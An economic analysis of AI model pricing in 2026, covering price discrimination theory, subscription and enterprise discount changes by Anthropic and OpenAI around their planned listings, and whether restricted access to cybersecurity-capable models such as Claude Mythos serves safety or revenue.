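Suppose that at a price of p dollars firms buy 100 − p units and individuals buy 60 − p, and that serving them costs nothing. The most profitable single price is $40, at which firms buy 60 units and individuals buy 20. With separate prices of $50 and $30, firms buy 50 and individuals buy 30. The total is still 80, but ten units now go to individuals who value them at $30 to $40 instead of firms that value them at $40 to $50. The seller gains $200, while buyers as a group lose $300.

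Opening a new market has the opposite effect. In the earlier example, separate prices bring in 1,000 individuals whom the high price excluded, and welfare rises by $30,000. *Welfare-increasing third-degree price discrimination* (Cowan, 2013) shows that welfare also rises when demand is less uneven, under some common assumptions about how buyers' valuations are spread.

Deneckere and McAfee (1996) showed in *Damaged Goods* that selling a deliberately damaged version of a product can leave everyone better off. The first menu in the table comes close. Compared with the single high price, the developer earns $5,000 more and each firm saves $250. Individuals can now use the model, but they are no better off because they pay all it is worth to them. However, the developer can degrade the limited version further and take back most of the firms' savings, as it does in the second menu.

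Varian also shows that sellers offer their lower prices to too few people. At the most profitable cut-off, extending the lower price to slightly more people would barely reduce the seller's profit and would help those people, so a developer's discount for students or start-ups will usually exclude some who should have it.

Many of an AI developer's customers are businesses that compete with each other, which makes price discrimination more harmful. Varian describes a 1987 model by Katz in which competing businesses pay different prices for an input. If none of the businesses makes the input itself, total output and welfare are lower than under a single price, and in some cases every buyer pays more.

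All these results measure welfare as buyers' benefit minus the cost of supply, so they leave out harms and benefits to anyone else. In the example, each additional individual adds $30 a month to welfare. If one individual in 10,000 used the model each month for a fraud or cyberattack that cost its victims $300,000, the expected harm would also be $30 per individual. Serving more individuals would then produce no net benefit, and if the expected harm were any higher, it would make society worse off. Some users also benefit strangers, for instance by finding and fixing security flaws. This measure of welfare therefore cannot show whether a developer should open a powerful model to more people.

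### Pricing a product that costs money to run

Most software costs almost nothing to supply to one more user, but every answer from an AI model uses chips and electricity. A firm that runs coding agents all day may cost many times as much to serve as a student, so a developer might limit a cheap plan to avoid losing money on heavy users. The same limit can also push firms towards a more expensive plan. Outsiders who do not know the developer's costs will struggle to tell the two motives apart.

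*Menu Pricing of Large Language Models* (Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin, 2025) models a single seller whose customers differ in their tasks and in how much errors matter to them. The seller's best strategy is to offer a menu of two-part tariffs (a fixed fee plus a charge for use), with higher markups for more intensive users. A revised version describes contracts in which a customer commits to a total budget and divides it among kinds of tokens priced at marginal cost.

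A seller can profit while selling tokens at cost if it also charges a fixed fee. Suppose a customer values the first million tokens at $10, the second at $8, the third at $6, the fourth at $4 and the fifth at $2, and each million costs $3 to supply. If the seller charges only by use, its most profitable price is $8 per million, at which it sells two million tokens and makes a $10 profit. If it charges $3 per million, the customer buys four million, which are worth $28 to the customer and cost $12. The seller can then collect the $16 difference as a fixed fee. A seller with many kinds of customer cannot set the perfect fee for each, so it offers several token budgets and keeps the small ones too small to tempt large customers.

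Computing costs also justify some price differences between fast and slow services. A chip can process many customers' requests together, which makes each one cheaper but slower, so quick answers cost more to provide. McDougall and Sankaralingam (2026), in *Pricing Time, Not Just Tokens*, simulated fast and slow services on two generations of Nvidia chips. Impatient and patient buyers chose the service meant for them in 83% of 105 configurations. Offering two speeds earned 26% to 66% more than the best single speed when hardware costs were large relative to the value of a request. When requests were worth far more than the hardware costs, one fast service was enough.

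Zhong (2025), in *Pricing Access to Dynamic Information Services*, concludes that a developer should sell everyone the same undegraded model and limit how much they use it, which seems to contradict the damaged-goods argument. The conclusion differs because Zhong's buyers vary in urgency. A reporter with an evening deadline gains little from answers that arrive overnight, so a small allowance at a high price per unit is enough, while an analyst who can wait buys a larger allowance at a lower unit price. Making the model worse would reduce what both will pay. The result does not explain why developers sell several models of different quality, which Zhong attributes to other differences between customers and to the cost of training each model.

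The three models lead to different prices for heavy users. In Bergemann and colleagues' 2025 version, heavy users pay higher markups. McDougall and Sankaralingam find that the price of a task should not depend on volume, and in Zhong's model the unit price falls as the allowance grows. The results differ because the seller is uncertain about something different in each model. A volume discount is therefore weak evidence about whether a developer is exploiting its market power.

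Advertising gives a developer another way to serve people who would pay little. *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) models a platform that chooses the quality, advertising and price of each plan. In the model, advertising revenue makes it profitable to serve some people who would get nothing useful from a subscription-only service. But the platform also weakens its middle plans to make them less attractive to top subscribers, which lets it charge those subscribers more for the same service.

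The size of these effects depends on the economic model's inputs. If full advertising halves the usefulness of an answer (δ = 0.5 in the paper's notation) and the two advertising-revenue terms are λ = 0.2 and r̄ = 0.1, useful service reaches 70% of potential users instead of 50%, and the price for the highest payers rises by about 3%. Some users of the fully ad-supported plans gain, while those on the middle and ad-free plans lose. Ji and colleagues also find that a moderate limit on advertising can be better for users as a whole than either no limit or a ban.

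Developers can also influence spending through default settings. *Keep, Customize, or Exit* (Gundogan, Turkmen and Bastopcu, 2026) studies a provider that sets both the token price and how many tokens a model spends on reasoning by default. The default changes how much reasoning people buy only if they would rather not bother adjusting it. For those people, a longer default could raise the bill at the same listed price.

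### Fixed costs and open-weight rivals

A developer spends heavily on training a model before selling any access to it. Suppose the model in the first example also costs $110,000 a month in research and training. The single high price earns $98,000 and the menu with the mildly limited version earns $103,000, so a developer restricted to either would not build the model. Separate prices or the menu with the more degraded version would cover the cost. Hausman and MacKie-Mason make a similar argument about patents, that price discrimination can open new markets, spread costs over more units and reward invention. This is a serious defence of charging businesses more, but it depends on the research being worth its cost to society.

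Competition limits how much a developer can earn by charging users different prices. Perfect competition would rule out price discrimination altogether, but sellers in many ordinary markets have some power over price even though they have rivals. *Price Discrimination and Competition* (Stole, 2007) lists studies of price discrimination in such markets, including petrol, coffee and ketchup.

For AI, the most important limit is probably the open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. If such a model would leave each of the 100 firms $500 better off after paying to run it, each firm will pay at most $500 for the developer's full model. If it would also leave each individual $40 better off, individuals will pay the developer at most $10. That is less than the $20 it costs to serve each of them, so the developer stops selling to individuals.

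The evidence fits this pattern fairly well. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that open models performed best at low and medium costs on a test of scientific reasoning, while closed models mostly led at the top end. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) estimated that prices halved every 1.1 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones, but found no steady decline for flagships, partly because reasoning models cost on average 31.5 times as much as others. Reasoning models use more computing, though, so market power does not explain the whole premium.

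*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that open models on the marketplace OpenRouter cost about 90% less than closed ones of similar measured intelligence, yet handled less than 30% of tokens. Most firms that used several models sent more than 90% of their requests to one. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us* adds that a new model rarely draws much demand from users of rival developers' models. This loyalty gives developers room to charge users different prices for the same model, as does the wide gap between Anthropic's revenue and its cost of serving tokens.

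Open models' growing share of use at Vercel suggests that developers' room to charge different prices may be shrinking. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) found that the capability gap between the best open model and the frontier roughly halved over its sample, from 0.76 to 0.39 standard deviations. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites one developer's estimate that an hour of AI-assisted coding costs about $10 with a leading American model and less than 50 cents with the Chinese model DeepSeek. As open models improve, a developer that degrades its cheap version to protect sales of the expensive one risks losing customers to models they can download for free.

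## How did AI developers change their prices as the listings approached?

AI developers cut many list prices in 2026, but some customers paid more. Anthropic and OpenAI both reduced what heavy users could get for a flat monthly fee, and Anthropic ended large customers' discounts as soon as those customers had used up their contracts. OpenAI offered some of Anthropic's customers discounts of 30% to 40%. Most of these changes came in the six months before Anthropic's listing, but a shortage of computing power and the rivalry between the two companies explain them at least as well as the listing does.

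### What a $200 subscription buys

Subscribers who use their whole allowance pay far less per token than customers on metered prices, although a token costs the developer about the same to produce either way. This is price discrimination through a menu of plans. Anyone can choose the flat-rate plan, but its usage limit is too low for a large firm.

Subscribers can see what percentage of their five-hour and seven-day allowances they have used, but not how many tokens those allowances contain. Megalaa, Kan and Patel (2026), in *Anthropic Subscriptions Offer 5x+ More Value Than OpenAI*, worked out the allowances by experiment for the research firm SemiAnalysis. They sent a model the same request many times, worded to use mostly one type of token, and recorded how far the usage meter moved. They tested new input, output, and text that the model stores and rereads during a long conversation separately,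 because each type uses up the allowance at a different rate.

If 100,000 output tokens moved the weekly meter by 1%, the plan would allow 10 million output tokens a week. AllMind gives the metered price of Fable 5.1, Anthropic's top model on general sale at the time, as $50 per million output tokens, so a week's allowance would be worth $500.

Michael Parekh, who writes a newsletter on the AI business, reports the main results in *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Subscription Value Gap* (2026). A $200 OpenAI plan covered about $2,897 of GPT-6 Astra at metered prices, so a subscriber who used it all paid about 7 cents per dollar of usage. A $200 Anthropic plan covered about $2,485 of Fable 5.1, which used only half the plan's allowance because Anthropic caps the share that can go to Fable. On the mid-priced models that each company recommends for everyday work, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 gave about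 five times the value of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol.

Few subscribers use everything they pay for, so these figures overstate the usual gap. A better guide is SemiAnalysis's rough estimate that subscriptions bring in 10% of Anthropic's revenue but can take over 40% of the computing it uses to answer requests. Other customers would then supply 90% of the revenue and use less than 60% of the computing, so they would pay more than six times as much as subscribers for the same amount of computing. SemiAnalysis thinks the cheap plans can still make sense as marketing.

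Comparisons over time are less reliable. In June, SemiAnalysis found that a subscriber could use $8,000 worth of tokens on a $200 Claude plan and, according to TechSpot, about $14,000 worth on OpenAI's. The later figures are much lower, but the June test covered older models and different tasks. The measure also depends on list prices. When OpenAI cut the metered price of GPT-6.1 Sol without changing subscribers' token limits, the dollar value of their plans fell, even though subscribers could use the model as much as before.

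### How Anthropic and OpenAI narrowed the gap

In April, Anthropic stopped letting customers run heavy agents built by other software companies on its flat-rate plans. Unlike a person typing questions, an agent can send requests all day. Customers who would have paid much more had been able to run these agents for a flat fee, and now they had to pay by the token.

In June, Anthropic launched Fable 5 at twice the price of Opus. Subscriptions covered it for two weeks, after which subscribers had to pay for each use. This was versioning, though part of the price difference may reflect higher running costs, which Anthropic does not publish. By October, subscriptions again included Fable, now version 5.1, subject to the cap.

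In late September, OpenAI halved the number of tokens in its $200 plan, immediately for new subscribers and from 29 October for existing ones. It also introduced a $500 plan with an "Ultrafast" mode. The heaviest users must pay $500 for only about 21% more use of Astra than they used to get for $200.

The change also removed a quantity discount. The old $200 plan gave roughly twice as much per dollar as the $100 plan, which gave about twice as much as the $20 plan when used for Astra. All of OpenAI's plans from $100 up now give the same number of tokens per dollar, as Anthropic's plans already did.

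Anthropic wanted to reduce its usage limits further but repeatedly backed down. Megalaa and colleagues attribute this to OpenAI, which had won over programmers by resetting their usage counts for free. When Anthropic released Opus 5.5 in September, it instead raised the Opus token limits by about 20% on its Max plans and 50% on the cheaper Pro plan.

Some price rises of this kind may go unnoticed, because a developer can make each token use up more of the allowance without announcing it or changing the monthly fee. Anthropic lists changing usage limits among the risks in its prospectus, according to *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026).

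### Discounts for large customers

Companies that promise to spend millions of dollars a year with Anthropic get around 15% off its list prices. *AI: Anthropic's Hard Cap vs OpenAI's Soft Touch* (Parekh, 2026), which relays interviews with software buyers, reports that the discount stops once a customer reaches the limit in its contract. A firm whose contract covers tokens with a list price of $10 million would pay $8.5 million for them, but the next $1 million's worth would cost the full $1 million instead of $850,000, or about 18% more per token. The firm can avoid this by signing a new contract, and one buyer described getting calls from Anthropic's sales team "the second you hit the cap".

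OpenAI is more lenient, letting customers keep the discount until the end of the following month while they negotiate. Amazon, Microsoft and Google usually keep discounting cloud spending above the promised amount until the agreement ends. The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending*, the original report, describes Anthropic as "flexing its muscle".

A discount for promising to spend more lets customers choose from a menu of prices, but Anthropic's cut-off also brings it closer to charging each customer an individual price. When a customer reaches its limit, Anthropic knows how quickly the customer got there and can set the next offer accordingly. The policy affects many companies, since more than 1,000 spent over $1 million each with Anthropic in the year to June.

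OpenAI used discounts to win those customers. *AI: Anthropic's Margin, OpenAI's Opportunity* (Parekh, 2026) describes several cases:

- Replit, a coding app, received more than 30% off a contract worth over $100 million a year. It had planned to stay with Anthropic, which would extend an earlier discount only if Replit promised to spend more.
- DataCamp, which teaches data skills online, was offered 40% off if it also replaced Claude Code with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex.
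- An American bank that had begun moving work to Claude doubled its ChatGPT accounts to 500 and still paid about $40,000 a year. That is less than $7 an account each month, compared with a usual price of over $20.

These offers combine two forms of price discrimination. OpenAI charges less to a group it can identify, its rival's customers, and then negotiates the price with each one. It also discounted new models by 50% for customers who reach them through intermediaries such as OpenRouter and Vercel. This group pricing by sales channel makes sense because these customers can compare many developers' models in one place and switch easily.

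The discounts are expensive for OpenAI, which has projected that its computing costs will be well above its revenue this year. Anthropic had more profit to lose from discounts. It told at least one business partner that its gross margin on existing models was about 75%.

### Consumer plans and faster answers

Google made the clearest cuts for consumers. In May it reduced its top AI subscription from $250 a month to $200, and in June its entry-level plan from $7.99 to $4.99, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Price War Is Great News for Consumers* (2026). Until then, competition on consumer prices had been fiercest in emerging markets, where lower prices were a form of group pricing based on the customer's location. Google's June cut brought that competition to Americans as well.

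Meta, which has always funded its services through advertising, instead began testing AI subscriptions in May at $7.99 to $19.99 a month, and it has considered charging $199.99 for an agent called Hatch. Adding paid plans to a free service gives users a choice, and those who would pay nothing still bring in advertising revenue. Anthropic sells no advertising, so it has to earn money from light users directly. According to Rijo, staff who use Claude at large organisations for work other than coding cost their employers less than $75 a month on average.

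Anthropic and OpenAI also charge more for speed. SemiAnalysis describes a "fast mode" that answers about 2.5 times as quickly for six times the price, and a "priority" service with a firmer speed guarantee, such as more than 50 tokens a second at least 99% of the time. This is versioning, because customers choose which service to buy. The model is the same, but faster answers cost more to provide, so the sixfold price is discriminatory only if the cost rises less than sixfold. Neither company publishes the figures needed to check this.

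### Lower list prices and customers who switched

OpenAI cut the list price of one of its main models by 80% in July, and Anthropic cut the list price of Opus by 20% in September, according to Kitson. Both cuts applied to every buyer, so they involved no price discrimination. When OpenAI released its next models later in September, Altman advertised them as "half the price per token, and even less per task".

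Customers care more about the price of a task than the price of a token. Anthropic says in its prospectus that Opus 5.5 reduced the cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5. If the price per token fell by 20%, Opus 5.5 must have used about 25% fewer tokens per task, since 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6.

A cheaper model can also cost more overall if it makes more mistakes. PitchBook (2026) calls the price war "a trap" for this reason. Suppose a cheap model costs $1 an attempt and fails 30% of the time, an expensive one costs $3 and fails 5% of the time, and each failure wastes $10 of staff time. A finished task then costs about $5.70 with the cheap model and $3.70 with the expensive one. But the argument depends on a large difference in reliability, and many customers have decided that cheaper models are good enough.

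Business customers were already worried about their bills when Anthropic filed its draft prospectus. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), a consultant described a client that had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. Matt Rogers, who runs the recycling company Mill, called the risk of businesses moving to cheaper models "existential". By August, Fable 5 still accounted for no more than about 11% of spending on Anthropic's tools among 70,000 companies tracked by the payments firm Ramp. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Customers Switch to Cheaper Models Ahead of IPO* (2026) quotes Miles Clements of Accel, a large investor in Anthropic, as saying that "most people don't need to operate at the frontier."

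Others moved work to OpenAI. At Rippling, which makes personnel software, Anthropic's share of the engineers' AI coding work fell from 57% in May to 18% in October, while OpenAI's rose from 16% to 52%. Rippling wanted to cut costs and found OpenAI cheaper. CodeRabbit, which reviews code and spends tens of millions of dollars a year on AI, also made OpenAI its main supplier. Price was not always the reason. The coding app Cursor moved work away from Anthropic after SpaceX, which develops the competing Grok models, bought it in June.

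Replit switched AI models with only hours of code changes, and moved its products over in a few days. This is surprising because most firms on OpenRouter send nearly all their requests to one model. Evidently, a customer can use one model for months and still leave within a week for a big enough discount. Companies such as Replit and Cursor have the strongest reason to switch, because they resell AI to their own users and keep the difference between what they charge and what they pay.

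### Do the price changes fit the listings?

The table sets the main changes against each developer's position at the time.

| 2026 | Developer | Stock-market position | Change | Form of price discrimination | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic | Private | Bars heavy third-party agents from flat plans | Enforces a menu | Heavy users pay more |
| May–June | Google | Long listed | Cuts two consumer plans | Menu | Consumers pay less |
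| May | Meta | Long listed | Tests paid plans | Menu | Some users start paying |
| June | Anthropic | Draft prospectus filed | Launches Fable 5 at twice the price of Opus | Versioning | New expensive option |
| July | OpenAI | Draft prospectus filed | Cuts one model's price fivefold | None | All its buyers pay less |
| September | Anthropic | Draft prospectus filed | Cuts Opus by 20% | None | All its buyers pay less |
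| September | OpenAI | Listing postponed | Halves the use allowed on its $200 plan | Menu | Heavy users pay more |
| By early October | Anthropic | About to publish its prospectus | Ends discounts at the contracted limit | Menu, individual prices | Large customers pay more |
| By late October | OpenAI | Listing postponed | Offers Anthropic's customers 30–40% off | Group and individual prices | Those customers pay less |

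A price change shortly before a listing may have had another cause. It is hard to test whether the listing was responsible because investors may reward either profit or growth, so almost any change in the table could be described as preparation for the stock market.

There is no obvious difference between how listed and private developers set prices, which suggests that the stock market isn't the main influence. Google cut its prices while Meta began charging, although both have been listed for many years. PitchBook reports that Meta sells access to its Muse Spark model near or below cost because its advertising revenue lets it afford to make AI cheap for everyone. SpaceX had been listed for only a month when it updated its Grok model in July, and PitchBook still considered Grok the best value on paper, even though the business behind it was losing more than $6 billion a year. Moonshot, which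 is private, charges half as much for its Kimi model as Opus 5.5 costs.

Established software companies were discounting AI too. The Information's *Software Firms Discount AI to Keep Customers From Anthropic, OpenAI* names Amazon, Microsoft, Figma and Workday, whose customers had grown tired of changing prices. All four companies were already publicly traded, so an approaching IPO cannot explain their discounts.

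OpenAI offers a rough test of whether an approaching listing affects prices, because its listing moved further away during the year. It considered large price cuts in the same week in June that it filed its draft prospectus, according to ANI's *OpenAI Considers Price Cuts Before IPO Debut* (2026). But it was still discounting in October, after Altman had ruled out a listing in 2026, and it halved its $200 plan within weeks of his announcement. Neither the discounts nor the change to the plan seems to have depended on an imminent share sale, though a company that hopes to list in 2027 still wants good figures.

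Anthropic's September price cut also fits poorly with the simplest version of the theory, in which managers inflate revenue just before selling shares. Anthropic says price cuts and contractual discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million in the third quarter, the last full quarter that investors saw before the IPO. At $88 of market value for each dollar of quarterly revenue, that amounts to more than $50 billion of valuation. The actual loss was smaller, because some customers would have left without the cuts. Still, a company concerned only with that quarter could have delayed the September cut until October.

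### Scarce computing, rivalry and falling costs

A shortage of computing capacity explains most of the changes that made heavy use more expensive. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) report in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* that Anthropic usually orders capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. When demand exceeds the forecast, it must rent more at short notice or ration what it has. In the third quarter its computing costs rose by 77%, much faster than its revenue. During a shortage, every subscriber request uses capacity for which a metered customer would pay several times as much. Anthropic would therefore have had good reason to exclude third-party agents and end discounts at the limit even if it had never planned to sell shares.

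Competition explains why a developer would cut its prices even when it is short of computing power. Bonggolto (2026), in *OpenAI could cut ChatGPT prices to win you over from Claude*, relays The Wall Street Journal's report that OpenAI wanted to cut prices before Anthropic did and to win back business customers. Competition also led Anthropic to back down over subscription limits more than once. Going ahead would have improved its margins as it prepared for its IPO, but it was more afraid of losing programmers to Codex.

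The cost of serving a model also fell. SemiAnalysis reports that Nvidia's Blackwell chips can produce 30 times as many tokens a second on advanced models as the previous generation did a year earlier. The new chips cost more, so the cost per token fell by less than a factor of 30, but probably by enough to allow a 20% price cut without reducing margins.

OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said that use of a model called Luna rose tenfold after a price cut in the summer. She was probably referring to the fivefold cut in July. If so, ten times the use at a fifth of the price would double the revenue from Luna. Profit would rise only if each token cost OpenAI less than a ninth of the old price to serve. If serving cost more than that, the cut would increase sales but reduce profit, which suits a company whose investors are watching growth.

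The two companies' competitive positions fit the pattern of discounts better than their listing plans do. Anthropic was ahead with business customers and had little spare capacity, so it resisted discounting, while OpenAI was behind and offered whatever discounts it needed to win customers. Anthropic's refusal to renew Replit's discount is especially hard to attribute to the IPO alone, because it lost Anthropic most of a very large customer's spending shortly before investors began asking about slower growth.

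### What companies and investors said

None of the executives or investors quoted in this coverage said that a developer had changed a price because of its listing. Altman described rising costs as a huge problem for customers, and Clements was explaining why customers chose older models. The early Anthropic investor who spoke to Axios called customers' growing attention to their bills a risk worth monitoring, which shows that investors were watching prices but not that they asked for a change.

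The link between Anthropic's pricing and its IPO comes from commentators. Parekh gives three reasons for Anthropic's firmness on discounts: its lead over OpenAI, the shortage of computing power, and the IPO. Parekh argues that the policy protects the margins investors will look at. In June, Forrester advised customers to avoid long contracts because it expected pressure from the stock market to change how Anthropic behaved. Both arguments are reasonable, but neither is based on knowledge of how Anthropic made its pricing decisions.

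The companies later used their price cuts to appeal to investors. Friar described Luna's growth at a Goldman Sachs conference, and Anthropic put the 40% fall in cost per task in its prospectus. A manager who expects to present a decision to investors may well have them in mind when making it. The evidence probably supports only the conclusion that the approaching listings gave both companies another reason, besides scarcity and competition, to change their prices as they did.

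Outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic's average price rose or fell. Strauss and O'Reilly point out that its prospectus gives neither the number of tokens it sold nor its revenue per token. They also note that more than 40% of its revenue comes through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but the prospectus doesn't give separate figures for each. American oil and gas producers must report how much they sell and the average price they receive. If Anthropic reported the same two figures each quarter, investors could see whether its first results as a listed company came from selling more tokens or charging more for them.

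## When is restricted access a safety measure, and when is it a way to charge more?

In 2026 several AI developers gave approved customers the first or only access to models that are unusually good at cybersecurity. Such a restriction can keep a dangerous capability from people likely to misuse it, or it can reserve the best product for whoever pays most. The two look alike from outside because both admit rich, respectable companies. The test is how the developer treats dangerous customers who have money and harmless ones who don't. By that test, Anthropic's and OpenAI's cybersecurity restrictions seem to be mainly safety measures that also helped business, while xAI's decision to limit image generation to subscribers was closer to an ordinary paywall.

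### A bank, a volunteer group and an anonymous buyer

Suppose a developer has a model that finds security flaws, and it costs the developer $5,000 to check and serve each applicant. A bank wants to test its own systems, a volunteer group wants to repair free software that millions of people use, and a third applicant won't give a name.

| Applicant | Pays | Public benefit | Expected harm | Developer's profit | Gain to society |
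|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | $100,000 | $0 | $1,000 | $95,000 | $94,000 |
| Volunteer group | $2,000 | $30,000 | $1,000 | −$3,000 | $26,000 |
| Anonymous buyer | $50,000 | $0 | $200,000 | $45,000 | −$155,000 |

The last column is the payment (taken as the value of access to the applicant) plus the public benefit, minus the harm and the $5,000.

A developer that restricts access for profit admits the bank and the anonymous buyer and earns $140,000, while one that restricts it for safety admits the bank and the volunteers and earns $92,000. Since both admit the bank, the way to judge a developer's motives is by its decisions on the other two applicants, not by a list of famous banks it has admitted.

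A high price is a poor substitute for checking buyers. At a flat $60,000, only the bank would buy. That price would exclude this anonymous buyer but also the volunteers, and a criminal group with a bigger budget would still be able to buy access.

The anonymous buyer is profitable only because other people suffer the harm. If the developer bears a share s of it, through lawsuits, lost customers or a lower share price, its profit from this buyer is:

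$50,000 − $5,000 − s × $200,000

This falls to zero when s is 22.5%. Above that, even a developer that cares only about profit will refuse the sale. But bearing the harm gives it no reason to admit the volunteers, because admitting them would lose it at least $3,000 in any case, so someone has to subsidise them. A developer may do so for publicity, so a little free access for well-known good causes is weak evidence of concern for safety. Free access is stronger evidence if it is generous, long-lasting and open to little-known applicants.

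Good checks on buyers reduce the conflict between profit and safety. An expected harm of $200,000 per buyer could mean that one anonymous buyer in 100 will do $20 million of damage while the other 99 are harmless. The developer would make a profit of $4.5 million by selling to all 100 and nothing by refusing them all. A check that identified the attacker would prevent the $20 million of damage and reduce profit by only $45,000. No real check is that accurate, but this potential benefit is why developers increasingly verify identities instead of selling to everyone or no one.

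### The terms of five restrictions

| Restriction (2026) | Stated reason | Who got access | Price | Free access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok images on X, January | Hold abusers accountable | Paying subscribers | A few dollars a month | Ended |
| OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, from February | Equip defenders but not attackers | Verified people and firms | No separate fee reported | $10m grant programme |
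| Claude Mythos Preview, April | The model can find and exploit software flaws | About 50 organisations, later about 200 | $25 per million tokens read, $125 per million written | Up to $100m of credits, with no fixed end date |
| Data retention on Claude Fable 5, June | Detect misuse spread over many requests | Anyone who let Anthropic store prompts for 30 days | $10 and $50 | Included in paid plans until 22 June |
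| Gemini 4 Carbon, October | Give defenders a head start | A small group of cyber defenders, for 13 days | Then part of a $99.99 monthly plan | None reported |

### Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April but did not put it on general sale. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Through the project, Anthropic gave defenders access to the model so they could repair their software before attackers had a similar one.

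The first users were eleven outside partners, including Apple, Cisco, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. The $100 million of credits averaged about $2 million per organisation, enough for 16 billion tokens of output. Honouring the credits probably cost Anthropic much less than $100 million. If serving Mythos cost about 15% of its price, roughly the company-wide figure for the first half of the year, Anthropic would have spent $15 million and given up whatever other customers would have paid for the same scarce computing capacity. Anthropic also gave $4 million in cash to open-source security groups, the closest real equivalent of the volunteers.

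On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it chose them because a successful attack on their software could be catastrophic, and for most of them could affect more than 100 million people. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also received access, according to a Financial Times report relayed in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Anthropic's stated criterion is danger to the public, not payment. But nearly all organisations of that size have money, so most of them are like the bank in the example, and their admission doesn't tell us much about whether Anthropic restricts access for safety or to charge more.

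Tech Newsday's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos to 150 organizations across 15 countries* (2026) notes that the expansion came a day after Anthropic announced that it had confidentially filed for an IPO. The timing was convenient for Anthropic, but Glasswing's members had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in its first eight weeks, which was reason enough to expand the program.

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and offered Mythos 5 to vetted users. The two share an underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that Fable passes some risky cybersecurity and biology requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and that Anthropic expected this to divert some legitimate security work too. A week earlier Anthropic had written that, to its knowledge, nobody had yet developed safeguards robust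 enough to release Mythos-level capabilities generally. Fable's launch seems consistent with that statement only because Anthropic accepted safeguards that were too broad.

Anthropic charged the same price for Fable and Mythos, although Fable looks like a deliberately damaged version of Mythos. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, both cost $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written. A company that damages a product to raise revenue would charge more for the full version. Anthropic vetted people for access to Mythos, and nobody could pay to get past Fable's blocks.

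The price of Mythos has also fallen as access has widened. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists the November version at $8 and $40, 68% less than Mythos Preview. A seller using scarcity to keep prices up would be very unlikely to make such a cut. But falling computing costs and stronger rivals may explain part of it, and approved users can still pay double for faster answers.

### What applicants must prove

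In October Anthropic replaced its separate arrangements with three levels of access, set out in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

| Level | Typical work | Who may apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised test attacks | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
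| Specialized | Authorised tests of critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

The programme serves volunteers fairly well. An unpaid maintainer of open-source software can apply for Defense access with government photo identification and an ordinary paid subscription. An earlier version of Anthropic's rules described the programme as free to join. Subscribers on the cheaper Pro plan must pay for Mythos by the token, but $2,000 would buy 50 million output tokens from the latest version, compared with 16 million from Mythos Preview. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* adds that open-source projects can apply to a fund for help repairing flaws.

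The higher access levels favour established organisations. An in-house team applying for Red Team access needs proof of a security programme, such as an audit certificate or a scheme that has paid outsiders to report flaws for at least a year. Small testing firms have a separate route that requires a year-old business registration, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. Both must also run background checks and control their staff's devices. These are sensible precautions for a tool that can write working attacks, but they are expensive, so access rules designed purely for safety will still exclude some people who can't afford to comply.

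Developers rarely say whom they have refused, so outsiders have to rely mostly on the published rules to judge whether developers turn away dangerous buyers who can pay. Anthropic may refuse an organisation if it cannot confirm the applicant's identity, if someone could force the organisation to hand over its access, or if the tools might end up elsewhere. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Many of those have large budgets, so this caution probably costs Anthropic revenue.

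Anthropic and the US government jointly review every Specialized applicant. The government also used export controls to temporarily suspend access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic later restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations that the government had approved.

Members need separate approval to use their access to serve their own customers, and Google likewise forbids partners from selling or sharing access to its cyber models. Such a rule stops a dangerous tool from reaching people nobody has checked. It also makes it easier to charge customers different prices. Because the rule serves safety and profit equally well, it can't be used to tell which one motivated it.

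### OpenAI's wider gate

OpenAI began its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February, two months before Glasswing. In April it added levels of verification, the highest of which unlocked GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with fewer restrictions on security work. Individuals could prove their identity online, and businesses could ask their OpenAI representative for access, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). *OpenAI Scales Verified Access to GPT-5.4-Cyber for Defenders* summarises a plan to admit thousands of people and hundreds of teams. An example published by OpenAI shows that when GPT-5.5 blocks an ordinary user's security request, it can point the user to the programme's application.

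Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's access for verified users with the roughly 40 organisations then getting Mythos Preview. In the spring, an unknown researcher with little money had a much better chance of getting access from OpenAI. Its screening was less strict about dangerous buyers, though, because an identity check doesn't establish what someone intends. It may still deter people who fear being traced.

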